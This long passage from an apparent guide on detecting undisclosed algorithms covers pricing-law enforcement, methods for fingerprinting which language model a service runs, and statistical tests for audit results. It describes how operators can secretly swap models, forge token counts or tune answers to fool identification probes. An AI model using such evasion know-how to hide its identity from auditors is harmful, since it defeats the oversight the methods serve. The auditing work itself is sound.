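The state attorney general enforces the law and may act on a consumer's report without proof that anyone was injured, which avoids the standing problem that testers face in federal court. But the attorney general must first send a letter telling the company to stop by a deadline. The office can ask a court for an order and a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation under this law only if the violation continues past that deadline. A company that complies in time pays nothing under the law, and testers would need to repeat their test after the deadline to show that the violation had continued.

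In the best-documented enforcement step so far, Attorney General Letitia James wrote to Instacart about its price tests on January 8, 2026. Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document "Price Experiments"* reports that she gave the company until January 29 to provide records of the experiments and of the screens customers saw. She also asked how Instacart had chosen customers for the tests (Godoy, 2026), which the volunteers' screenshots could not show. Instacart replied that it believed it was fully compliant.

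The dispute is partly about what counts as using personal data. According to the law firm Proskauer, the attorney general's letter says the law covers an algorithm that uses a consumer's behaviour and other personal data to inform the price. A purely random test might fall outside that description. But if the software keeps each shopper in the same price group, it has to recognise the shopper's account or device, and an account number is personal data under the law's definition. The law's text doesn't make clear whether using the number only to assign shoppers to price groups at random counts as using it to set the price.

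The law may not last. A federal judge dismissed the National Retail Federation's free speech challenge in October 2025 (Berg, 2025, *Retailers Lose Bid To Ax NY Algorithmic Pricing Law*). The case was before the Second Circuit in February, when the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief. In June 2026 state legislators voted to ban most such pricing. As of November 19, Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the bill (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). One version of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would remove the notice requirement and forbid using personal data to offer different customers different prices, with exceptions for some openly advertised discounts. Maryland and Connecticut have already restricted the practice (Silverstein, 2026, *Connecticut becomes second state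 to regulate dynamic pricing*).

### How paired shoppers could check for a missing notice

ConsumerAffairs' *Algorithmic pricing law takes effect in New York* advises shoppers to compare prices with someone else. This is a sensible start, but two people can get different prices from a random draw, as in the Instacart test. To show that personal data affected the price, the investigator has to control that data.

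*Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), by Hannak, Mislove, Wilson and colleagues, compared accounts that differed in one feature and, as a control, ran an identical twin account at the same time. It found, for example, that the travel sites Cheaptickets and Orbitz offered logged-in members lower prices on some hotel rooms.

A test under the New York law could work as follows. An online shop sells headphones and posts no notice. Twenty volunteers in the state open new accounts and join no loyalty scheme. The investigator randomly assigns ten to spend a week looking at expensive models on the site and the other ten to look at cheap ones. At noon on a Tuesday, all twenty open the page for the same pair of headphones, select the same branch for collection and save the whole page, including the area around the price where the notice should be.

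Suppose nine of the ten shoppers who browsed expensive models see $89 and one sees $79, while in the other group one sees $89 and nine see $79. If browsing made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in that direction would occur about once in 1,800 tests. Because the shoppers were assigned to groups by drawing lots, differences in their incomes or phones do not plausibly explain the result. The shop has almost certainly used their browsing history, which is personal data, and no employee could have priced 20 page views by hand at noon. The table gives other possible results.

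| Prices the 20 shoppers see | Likely explanation | Is a notice missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Different, and they follow the assigned browsing | Software uses browsing history | Probably |
| Different, but equally mixed in both groups | A random experiment, or data the test did not vary | Unclear without the shop's records |
| The same for everyone, but changing through the day | Software follows demand or rivals | Probably not |
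| The same for everyone all week | No personalised price for this item, or none that the test could trigger | No evidence of it |

The volunteers don't have to buy anything, because the duty applies as soon as the shop displays the price. The law protects a person who is "seeking or solicited to purchase", and a shop that shows someone a price is arguably soliciting them even if they are only testing. An automated browser is not a person, so real shoppers make better witnesses. European consumer authorities could also buy the goods under a cover identity.

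Shops that post the notice could serve as the reference sample. If the same 20 shoppers found no difference in price at several shops that admit to using personal data, the test would be too weak to show that a shop without the notice does not use personal data.

### When workers pool their pay offers

Delivery and ride-share companies may use similar software to decide what to pay. This is harder for workers to test than for shoppers, because an app usually offers a given job to one person at a time, and the next job is longer, at a busier time or in another part of town. A low offer alone therefore doesn't show that an algorithm set the pay.

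Workers can investigate how their pay is set by pooling their records. In 2020, shoppers for the US delivery company Shipt suspected that a new formula had cut their pay. They sent screenshots of their earnings to an automated text service that the researcher Dana Calacci had built with them. The pooled data showed that about 40 percent were earning less than under the old formula. This confirmed a change in pay, but not that AI or personal data had caused it. To test whether personal data affected pay, workers would have to compare offers for jobs of similar length, distance and time of day, and see whether the remaining differences were correlated with something about the worker, such as how often they had accepted low offers.

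The companies' own records would be more direct evidence. On October 28, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices. Those that employ gig workers must also hand over the "inputs, tools and procedures" behind individual pay (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to reply. The inquiry is a market study, not a finding that any of them broke the law (Newsweek, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

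## Identifying the model behind a service

Once testers have good evidence that "Sophie", the letting agency's chat agent, is software, they may also want to know which language model writes the replies. They would not need to know this to apply New York City's proposed customer service rule, which covers any machine, but some other rules depend on the particular model.

### When the model's identity matters

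In April 2024 China's internet regulator told companies that build apps on a registered generative model to display the model's name and registration number. However, a company could display a registered model's number while running a cheaper, unregistered model. Connecticut will require employers to disclose a hiring tool's trade name from October 2027, but the trade name may not identify the underlying model. Talenteria, for example, lets some customers choose their own model.

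A regulator may also bar a developer from a market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. But DeepSeek publishes its models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so an Italian company can run a DeepSeek model on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data. To show a breach of the order, an investigator would have to find out where the users' data went as well as which model the company's chatbot runs on.

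Companies sometimes advertise one model and run another. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues audited unofficial resellers of well-known models in 2026 and found no match with the advertised model in about 46 percent of their checks.

An investigator may face three tasks, each needing different evidence: naming an unknown model, checking whether a service runs the model its operator claims, and showing that two services share a *configuration*, meaning the same model with the same instructions.

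### Naming an unknown model

Asking a model its name is unreliable even when nobody has instructed it to give a false one. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and the models learn the wrong identity from it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as OpenAI's GPT-4, and that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind as its developer. An operator can also assign a false name in the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that tell the model how to behave.

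LLMmap, a program that Pasquini and colleagues built, sends a service eight fixed questions and compares the answers with those of known models. A good question gets different answers from different models, but much the same answer from any one model whatever its system prompt. "Who created you?" works well because a model usually gives the same answer, even if it is false. Other useful questions mix several languages in one sentence or ask for something harmful, since models word their refusals differently. The researchers started with about 50 candidates and used a search program to find a small set that worked well together.

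The program converts each question and its answer into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small neural network then combines the results for all eight questions and picks the most likely model. To train it, Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications running 42 models. They gave each model 75 different setups, which varied the system prompt, the amount of randomness in the answers and extras such as document search. They then tested the program on setups with system prompts that were not used in training. It identified the right model 95 percent of the time after eight questions and 90 percent after three. It was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and most of those errors were confusions with closely related models, such as a version that another company had adapted.

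These figures assume that the model is one of the 42. Investigators can add a new model to the library without retraining the network, but accuracy for models added this way was 81 percent. A further step checks whether the model is in the library, and it was correct about 82 percent of the time. Without that step, the program labels every unknown model as the known one it most resembles.

Adapted models are a bigger problem, because companies often take a published model and train it further. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports that LLMmap, rerun on 22 such models, ranked the right parent model first for only five and in the top three for 11. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, correctly traced all 76 derived models to their families, but their method needs the models' weights, which an outside tester doesn't have.

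An operator who knows the questions can also interfere by changing the answers. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced every refusal and every answer that named a developer, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. Switching to other kinds of question restored most of the accuracy. Even ordinary requests, such as rewriting a sentence, identified models with high accuracy, though the program needed more of them. Such requests are also safer for a covert tester, since a customer who asks a letting agent how to build a bomb may be blocked or reported. The researchers ran LLMmap only on applications they controlled, and they urge users to get the owner's permission first. A tester looking for concealed AI can't do that, so the legal limits described earlier matter more.

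Ordinary conversation may be enough to identify the model if there are few candidates. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), a small language model played the customer in chats about subjects such as customer support and negotiation. A classifier that looked at word choice, punctuation and sentence length identified the other model with 98 percent accuracy. But it had only six models to choose from, and the researchers trained and tested it on conversations from the same collection. It might do worse with an operator whose instructions are unlike any in that collection.

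### Declarations and token counts

In an August 2026 study, Xi puts less trust in a model's writing style as evidence of its identity. The study concerns models that developers release anonymously, often to test them before an official launch. One of these, "Ox Alpha", appeared on August 20 on OpenRouter, a website that sells access to many companies' models. Users tried about 300 questions designed to make it reveal its developer, and none worked.

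Xi proposes a protocol with four stages, in this order:

1. Find archived copies of the model's page and record what its developer declared at launch, because the page may change later.
2. Compare those declarations with the platform's catalogue, for example on the longest text the model can read or write.
3. Compare how the unknown model and each remaining candidate divide text into *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a language model reads.
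4. Look at behaviour, such as which recent events the model knows about.

The catalogue listed 422 models when Xi investigated Ox Alpha. Only six entries had the same limits on both input and output.

The third stage works because each family of models has its own *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. Services often charge by the token and report how many each request contained. That count includes the hidden system prompt. If T is the number of tokens in a text, s the system prompt and u the user's message, the service reports

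C(u) = T(s) + T(u)

When two services use the same tokenizer, T(u) is the same for both. Subtracting one count from the other leaves

C₁(u) − C₂(u) = T(s₁) − T(s₂)

which doesn't depend on the message. A short question in English came to 102 tokens on Ox Alpha and 27 on GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. A long passage in Chinese came to 198 and 123. The difference was 75 both times.

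Testing only short messages can produce false matches. Three unrelated models also showed a constant or nearly constant difference from Ox Alpha on short questions. One of them was ruled out on a larger set that included long passages, where its difference ranged from 69 to 77. Xi therefore accepts a match only if the difference is exactly the same for long and short messages.

By August 23 this evidence pointed to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 line. Three days later Zhipu confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Questions about recent events had pointed to the older GLM-5, which supports Xi's decision to put behaviour last. LLMmap's eight questions also did poorly on these newer models. Xi asked GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash each question three times, and in 14 of 16 cases the model's answers differed. An investigator in late 2026 would face the same difficulty, although this was not a test of LLMmap's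 published accuracy because neither model was in its library.

Ox Alpha is the only case in which Xi completed the whole protocol before the developer revealed the model's identity. Xi did not deposit a prediction with an independent party beforehand, so readers have to rely on the dates of Xi's own files. A dishonest service can also forge its token counts. Xi simulated a service that claimed to run GLM-5.3 but ran another model, Kimi, and reported the counts GLM-5.3 would have produced. The forged counts passed the tokenizer comparison, and only the model's answers about its own identity revealed the substitution.

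One strength of the protocol is that it accepts "cannot attribute" as a result. Another anonymous model, Big Pickle, had gone unidentified for more than eight months when Xi examined it. The platform did not give Xi usable token counts, so Xi stopped after the catalogue stage and tentatively guessed that it was an older GLM model. A tester examining Sophie would have even less evidence, because a letting agency's chat window provides neither a catalogue entry nor a token count. Archived web pages could still help if the agency or its software supplier once named the model.

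### Checking a claimed model

Checking a claim about which model a service uses is easier in one respect, because the investigator needs answers from only one known model. But a language model can answer the same question in many ways, so two different answers don't prove that the models differ. The investigator has to compare the whole range of the service's answers with the known model's.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. Many companies sell access to models that others have published, and some save money by storing the weights less precisely, which changes the answers. The investigator sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are. The similarity k of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. Answers to different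 prompts have a similarity of zero. With N answers from each side, the distance between the two sides is

D = [Σ k(p, p′) + Σ k(q, q′)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ k(p, q) / N²

The first sum covers every ordered pair of different answers from the trusted model, the second does the same for the service, and the third covers every pair with one answer from each. D is the average similarity within the first set plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. It estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy*. If both sides run the same model in the same way, D should be close to zero.

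To judge whether D is too large to be due to chance, the investigator pools all the answers, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates D. Repeating this many times shows how large D tends to be when the split is random. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a D at least as large as the real one, the investigator concludes that the two sides differ.

For example, suppose the investigator asks each side four times to name a colour, a fruit and a city, and counts matching words instead of matching characters.

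| Trusted model | Service |
|---|---|
| blue, apple, Paris | red, apple, Tokyo |
| blue, apple, Rome | red, apple, Oslo |
| blue, mango, Paris | red, mango, Tokyo |
| green, apple, Paris | green, apple, Tokyo |

Two answers from the trusted model have 1.5 words in common on average, and so do two answers from the service. The 16 pairs that take one answer from each have 11 matching words in total, an average of about 0.69. D is therefore 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 11/16, or 1.625. There are 70 ways to assign four of the eight answers to the trusted model and the other four to the service. Only the actual assignment and the one that swaps the two groups give a D that large, so the probability of getting one by chance is 2 in 70, or about 2.9 percent. The investigator would conclude that the service is not answering as the trusted model does.

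In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each side of the comparison. When they compressed a model or added a watermark (a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written), the test detected the change in 77.4 percent of trials in the median case, though it often missed the mildest compression. When they substituted a different model, the test detected every swap except those between closely related Llama models, which it caught only about 75 percent of the time.

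They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the gaps were as wide as the one between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose services passed. The researchers declared this interest in the paper and published their data so that others can check the result.

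A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why. The company might have swapped the model, compressed it or changed the setting that controls randomness. The test is less useful on customer service because system prompts also change the answers. Sophie's model probably has a system prompt about flats and deposits that the investigator's copy lacks, so the agency could run exactly the model it claims and still fail. A fair comparison needs the same instructions on both sides. An investigator might come close by using a trial account with the agency's software supplier, and a regulator could demand the system prompt and run the test properly.

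Researchers have since developed variations. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then uses the local copy to calculate how probable the service's words are. The test requires the model's internal probabilities, so it suits models with published weights. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy to agents that use tools by comparing which tool they choose for a given task, though a customer usually can't see that choice.

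### Showing that two services share a configuration

Suppose one letting agency discloses that it uses a supplier's leasing assistant, and a second insists that its chat agent is a human employee. If the two chat agents appear to share a configuration, the second agency's claim is harder to believe, even if the investigator doesn't know which model either agent runs.

White and colleagues trained a program to detect whether two conversations came from the same agent. They tested it on system prompts that were not in its training data, and made the task harder by running both agents in every comparison on the same model. They measured its performance by *AUC* (area under the curve). The program scores each pair of conversations, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair from the same agent scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from different agents. Guessing gives 0.5 and a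 perfect program gives 1.

The program's AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50. With one conversation, it found 37 percent of true matches and wrongly matched about 10 percent of different agents. With 50, it found 76 percent and wrongly matched about 7 percent. When another model reworded every reply, the AUC fell by 0.10. Gao and colleagues' test had an AUC of only 0.60 on single conversations, but they designed it for many answers to the same prompts.

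White and colleagues also tried the program on the chat assistants of five real airlines. They removed the airlines' names, changed the destinations and flight details, and cut the opening message. The AUC was still 0.87 with one sample from each side and 0.93 with 50. This shows that the program can recognise the same assistant again, but differences in the airlines' baggage or refund rules might have made this easier. The airlines do not disclose their models or system prompts, so the researchers could not check whether the program would link two companies that use the same supplier.

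*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a copied system prompt is still recognisable when it runs on a different model. The researchers wrote three system prompts for each of eight kinds of task, including medical questions, sums and news summaries: an original, a reworded copy and an unrelated prompt from the same field. Four models from different developers answered 250 questions per task, three times under each prompt, which produced 288,000 responses across all the combinations. The researchers converted the answers into numbers, much as LLMmap does, and measured whether the copy's answers were closer to the original's than the unrelated prompt's were.

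The average AUC was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different models. It also depended heavily on the suspect's model, averaging 0.845 for Claude but only 0.665 for Qwen. In 11 of the 128 combinations, the method did no better than guessing. The researchers traced five of these to an error in loading their data, and most of the others involved very short answers or pairs of models with clashing styles.

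An operator could hide a shared prompt easily, or even by accident. Adding one sentence telling the model to write in a formal academic tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short, fixed answers. The same sentence made almost no difference on general knowledge questions, where the answers had more content.

Chen and colleagues suggest asking 25 questions three times each and averaging the three answers to each question. For each question, the investigator checks which is closer to the original service's average: the suspect service's average or one from an unrelated prompt. If the suspect is closer on more than half the questions, the investigator declares a match. Real copies were closer on about 79 percent of questions, so the researchers calculate that this rule would catch more than 99.9 percent of them. But an unrelated service should also be closer on about half the questions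 by chance, so the rule could wrongly flag about half of all unrelated services. If each question is an independent trial, requiring 18 of the 25 would wrongly flag about 2 percent of unrelated services and still catch about 85 percent of copies.

A chatbot's *retriever* may also help to link two services. Many chatbots look up passages in the company's documents before they answer, and the retriever is the model that finds the passages closest in meaning to the question. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, identified retrievers by adding specially chosen endings to questions. Each ending was designed to make one known retriever fetch passages on a particular topic, with little effect on other retrievers. If the chatbot's answer drew on that topic, they concluded that it used that retriever. They tested 53 retrievers but had access to only 19 of them beforehand,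 so for the other 34 the right answer was "unknown". They were right in 94.3 percent of attempts when they could see the top three passages in any order, and in 92.5 percent when they saw only the chatbot's answer.

A matching retriever is weaker evidence of concealed AI than a matching configuration, because employees may search the company's documents with the same software and write the answers themselves. Two companies that hire the same call centre may also sound alike because the staff follow one handbook. A match therefore supports a finding of undisclosed AI only alongside other evidence that the agent is a machine.

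### Updates and serving noise

A reference sample can go out of date within days. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that it agreed with them unusually readily. The company reversed the change within four days, and the model's name stayed the same. An investigator who collected reference answers that week would have been comparing later services with a version that no longer existed.

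Smaller changes happen all the time. OpenAI used to label answers with a system fingerprint, a code meant to identify the setup that had produced them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19 percent of a name's answers. Four of the names were dated versions, which users expect to stay fixed.

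The code can change when OpenAI moves a request to different hardware or updates its software, even if the weights are the same, so the 223 codes do not show that OpenAI served 223 models under one name. But such changes can still affect the answers. Different hardware and software can round numbers slightly differently, and when two words are almost equally likely, that difference can decide which one the model picks. Everything after that word may then change too.

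Investigators can allow for this noise by questioning the service and the known model during the same hours, and by comparing two batches from the known model with each other, which is another form of duplicate test. When Gao and colleagues compared models with themselves, their test reported a difference 4 to 7 percent of the time, close to the 5 percent false positive rate they had allowed. If a known model regularly fails to match itself, a mismatch with the service is not evidence of a swap.

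Investigators should also save and date every answer, because a test in March cannot establish which model a company ran in June. Regulators have already faced this problem. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version the company deployed as a fix.

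They also warn that no set of questions can prove a model's identity if the provider knows the questions and has tuned its replacement model to answer them like the original. The provider could solve this by running the model on secure hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact configuration. This would prove which model gave the answer, but the provider has to agree to it, and a company that conceals its AI has no reason to agree.

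### What the interface lets a tester see

Most of these researchers sent as many questions as they liked through an API, a direct connection for programmers. A tester posing as a customer sees much less. The table lists what each method requires.

| Method | What it can establish | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Which model in the library the service most resembles | Full answers to eight unusual questions |
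| Xi's protocol | The model's family, and sometimes its version | A catalogue entry and token counts |
| Model Equality Testing | Whether the answers differ from a known model's | About 250 answers, and the same instructions on both sides |
| Matching conversations | Whether two agents probably share a configuration | Ordinary chats, ideally 50 with each agent |
| Matching answers to set questions | Whether two services probably share a system prompt | About 75 answers of reasonable length, three to each of 25 questions |

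Matching conversations is the most practical of these methods for Sophie. Ten testers could each hold five ordinary chats with her about flats, and five more with an assistant that another agency has disclosed. They should leave out Sophie's stored answers to common questions, because these would match any agency that uses the same text, whatever model it runs. LLMmap's questions would be less useful, since many operators restrict their chatbots to the company's business. Testers could include some of the same features in a relevant question, for example by asking about the deposit in a mixture of French and English. They would first have to collect new reference answers from the known models.

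Hiring is much harder, because the tester may see only an invitation or a rejection. Telling 42 models apart would take at least six yes-or-no answers even if every answer were perfectly reliable, since five can distinguish only 32 possibilities. Real answers are noisy. Suppose chance reverses 40 percent of them. According to information theory, each answer then carries at most

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.029 bits

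of information. Picking one model out of 42 takes log₂ 42, or 5.4 bits, so the tester would need about 190 applications, even with ideally designed CVs.

Identifying the model would be easier with a shorter list of possible models. Language models tend to favour CVs they wrote, as the self-preference research described earlier found, so a tester could have two possible models rewrite the same CV and see which version the employer prefers. This would take fewer applications, but nobody has shown that it works on a real employer, and the two models might prefer the same version. Written feedback, or the candidate summary that a real applicant can sometimes obtain under data protection law, would give the tester far more text to compare.

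## How many tests to run and what a positive result is worth

In the test of the New York retailer described earlier, the CV that a language model had rewritten did better in eight of ten pairs and never did worse. This could be luck, or the retailer's recruiters might like polished writing. An investigator can usually rule out luck by sending enough pairs to the same employer, but also needs reference samples to rule out the recruiters' preference.

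### McNemar's test

Suppose the investigator runs a larger test and sends the retailer 50 pairs. In 32 of them, both applicants get the same answer. In 15, the retailer invites only the applicant with the rewritten CV, and in three it invites only the one with the human-written CV.

*McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, is a standard way to analyse such results. It uses only the 18 discordant pairs, since the other 32 don't show which version the retailer prefers. If the version made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 3, in either direction, is

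p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2¹⁸ = 0.0075

The numbers in brackets are how many sequences of 18 tosses contain zero, one, two or three tails, and 2¹⁸ is the total number of possible sequences. Luck alone would produce such a result about once in 133 tests.

This exact version of the test is conservative. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. With the limit on false alarms set at 5 percent, the exact version's false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7 percent. The paper recommends the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 816/2¹⁸, from the exact p-value and gives 0.0044. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent in every scenario, although this isn't guaranteed in general.

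The eight-to-none result in the smaller test has an exact p-value of 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, so it is almost as hard to explain by luck. A five-to-none result would give 0.0625, so the exact test cannot reach the usual 5 percent threshold with fewer than six discordant pairs, even if every pair favours the same version.

### Choosing the number of pairs

To plan a test, the investigator has to guess how often each version will win. Let s be the expected share of pairs that are discordant, and d the share that favour the rewritten CV minus the share that favour the human-written one. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987:

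n = [1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²)]² / d²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80 percent. If the rewritten CV wins 30 percent of all pairs and the human-written one wins 6 percent, s is 0.36 and d is 0.24, so the investigator needs 47 pairs. If the rewritten CV wins only 18 percent and the human-written one still wins 6 percent, d falls by half and the investigator needs 129 pairs.

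The formula is an approximation, and the exact test needs somewhat more pairs than it predicts. Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact test needed an average of 49 pairs for 80 percent power across a range of scenarios with a difference of 25 percentage points, while the mid-p version needed 43.

Ten pairs are enough only if the software's preference is strong. At the 30 and 6 percent rates, ten pairs would produce six or more discordant pairs only about 11 percent of the time. The trial run on recruitment platforms can give a first guess at the rates, but the rates also depend on how close the CVs are to the retailer's own cut-off.

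### Repeated tests of one operator

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, meaning that the result of one neither affects nor predicts the result of another. Fifty tests of one employer may not be independent. An employer that likes the first good applicant may ignore everyone who applies later, so one decision determines many results. *Adaptive Correspondence Experiments* (Avivi, Kline and colleagues, 2021) also warns that many applications to one job may alert the employer to the test.

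Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, re-examined three earlier hiring experiments to see whether a few applications could reveal discrimination at a particular job. They found that independence was a reasonable approximation when each job received eight applications, but expected it to fail with hundreds.

The investigator can also cause the problem. Suppose the 50 pairs use only five pairs of texts, each sent ten times under new names. If one rewritten CV happens to contain a word that the retailer's keyword filter favours, that accident could produce ten wins. Even a mild correlation matters. If results from the same text have a correlation of 0.1, the 50 pairs carry only as much information as

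50 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 26

independent ones. The investigator should therefore write new texts for each pair, spread the pairs over many branches and several weeks, and combine all results from one vacancy into a single figure before testing.

### Stopping early

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the investigator fixed the number of pairs in advance, so it does not suit a test that stops as soon as the result is clear. Checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first p-value under 5 percent raises the false alarm rate to about 14 percent. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get a false positive.

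*Sequential testing* solves this problem. One method treats the test as a series of bets. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes its measure of evidence as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if there is no real effect. Large winnings are therefore evidence of an effect.

Suppose the investigator starts with an imaginary $1 and expects the rewritten CV to win 80 percent of discordant pairs. Each win multiplies the stake by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each loss multiplies it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the rewriting makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely and the stake stays the same on average. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the investigator can check after every pair and stop as soon as the stake reaches $20, while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5 percent.

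Seven wins in a row are enough, as are nine wins with one loss or 13 with three. The 15 to 3 result would bring the stake to about $74. An investigator who doesn't know which version the software will prefer can put 50 cents on each. The same result would then bring the total to about $37, which is still enough.

If the true share is not 80 percent, the guarantee still holds, but the test may take longer or never finish. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried a betting test of this kind in simulations of services that partly replaced one language model with another. The test stopped after an average of about 28 queries when the substitute was a different-sized model from the same family, and about 68 when it was a distinct model. When only the setting that controls randomness had changed, the test almost never reached a conclusion within its limit of 200 queries.

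An investigator can also save applications by giving up early on vacancies that are unlikely to reveal anything. Avivi and colleagues simulated an auditor looking for racial discrimination who starts with strong applications under white names and gives up if the first three get no reply. At about 72 percent of the simulated jobs, none of the three got a reply. Giving up on these jobs, and on those that soon invited Black applicants, more than halved the applications needed to find a given number of discriminating jobs. The auditor first needed a pilot study to learn how employers typically respond. An investigator looking for undisclosed AI could likewise send one strong CV before sending pairs to a vacancy, though an invitation to either applicant in a pair would not be a reason to stop.

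### From different treatment to AI

A small p-value does not show that AI caused the difference. McNemar's test takes the pairs in which the retailer treated the two applications differently and checks whether it favoured one type of application more often than chance would explain. A human recruiter could also produce that result.

The *likelihood ratio* makes the comparison the investigator needs. It is the probability of the result if the operator uses AI, divided by its probability if people do the screening. Suppose that in the reference samples, employers known to use AI prefer the rewritten CV in 80 percent of discordant pairs and human recruiters prefer it in 60 percent. The likelihood ratio of a 15 to 3 result is then

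(0.8/0.6)¹⁵ × (0.2/0.4)³ = 9.4

An AI user is about nine times as likely as human recruiters to produce this result. The ratio changes with the recruiters' preference, as the table shows, but the p-value is 0.0075 in every row.

| Discordant pairs in which human recruiters prefer the rewritten CV | Likelihood ratio of a 15 to 3 result |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 74 |
| 60 percent | 9.4 |
| 70 percent | 2.2 |
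| 80 percent | 1 |

In the first row, recruiters have no preference, so the ratio equals the final stake in the betting test. An investigator who bets against the recruiters' 60 percent instead of a coin's 50 percent would have $9.40 after 18 discordant pairs. This is below the $20 threshold, so the test would have to continue.

The likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the reference samples. If the 60 percent comes from 20 discordant pairs judged by recruiters, the true figure could plausibly be between 36 and 81 percent. The ratio could then be anywhere from slightly below 1, which would make the result weak evidence against AI, to almost 5,000. With 200 discordant pairs, the plausible range narrows to between 53 and 67 percent, and the ratio to between about 3 and 37. The pairs should come from many recruiters, because the retailer's own staff may have stronger preferences than the average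 recruiter. A keyword filter could also explain the result, so it needs its own reference sample.

### Testing many operators

Suppose a regulator tests 400 employers and flags each one whose result crosses a fixed threshold. The test's *sensitivity*, the share of AI users that it flags, is 80 percent. Its *false positive rate*, the share of non-users that it flags, is 5 percent. If none of the 400 used AI, the regulator would still flag about 20 of them.

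The probability that a flagged employer really uses AI depends on the base rate, the share of all tested employers that do. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula that epidemiologists use for medical tests. With the false positive rate written as f, the sensitivity as S and the base rate as π, it is

P(AI | flagged) = Sπ / [Sπ + f(1 − π)]

| | Base rate of 30 percent | Base rate of 5 percent |
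|---|---|---|
| AI users among 400 employers | 120 | 20 |
| AI users flagged | 96 | 16 |
| Other employers flagged | 14 | 19 |
| Chance that a flagged employer uses AI | 87 percent | 46 percent |

At the lower base rate, more than half of the flagged employers would not be using AI, even though the test is the same. The regulator could raise the threshold. If this cut the false positive rate to 1 percent and the sensitivity to 60 percent, a flagged employer would have a 76 percent chance of using AI, but the test would miss 8 of the 20 AI users instead of 4.

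Testing the flagged employers again also helps, provided that the second test can't go wrong for the same reason as the first. If the two tests were independent and equally accurate, an employer flagged by both would have a 93 percent chance of using AI, even at the 5 percent base rate. But recruiters who prefer polished writing will probably still prefer it a month later, so repeating the same test could produce the same false positive. A different kind of evidence, such as the speed of replies at night, is a better second test.

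Kline and Walters faced the same problem when they asked how a regulator should choose which jobs to investigate for racial discrimination. They estimated that about 17 percent of jobs in one experiment discriminated against Black applicants. If the regulator sent each job two applications from each racial group and investigated whenever a conventional test was significant at the 1 percent level, most investigations would be mistaken. If it sent ten applications per job and investigated only where the probability of discrimination was at least 80 percent, it would investigate fewer than 0.2 percent of the jobs that did not discriminate, but it would catch only about 7.5 percent of those that did.

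Even when the false positive rate is low, a large share of positive results can therefore be false. In Avivi and colleagues' simulation, the auditor investigated only 1.3 percent of innocent jobs, but about 30 percent of the jobs it investigated were innocent, because innocent jobs greatly outnumbered the others.

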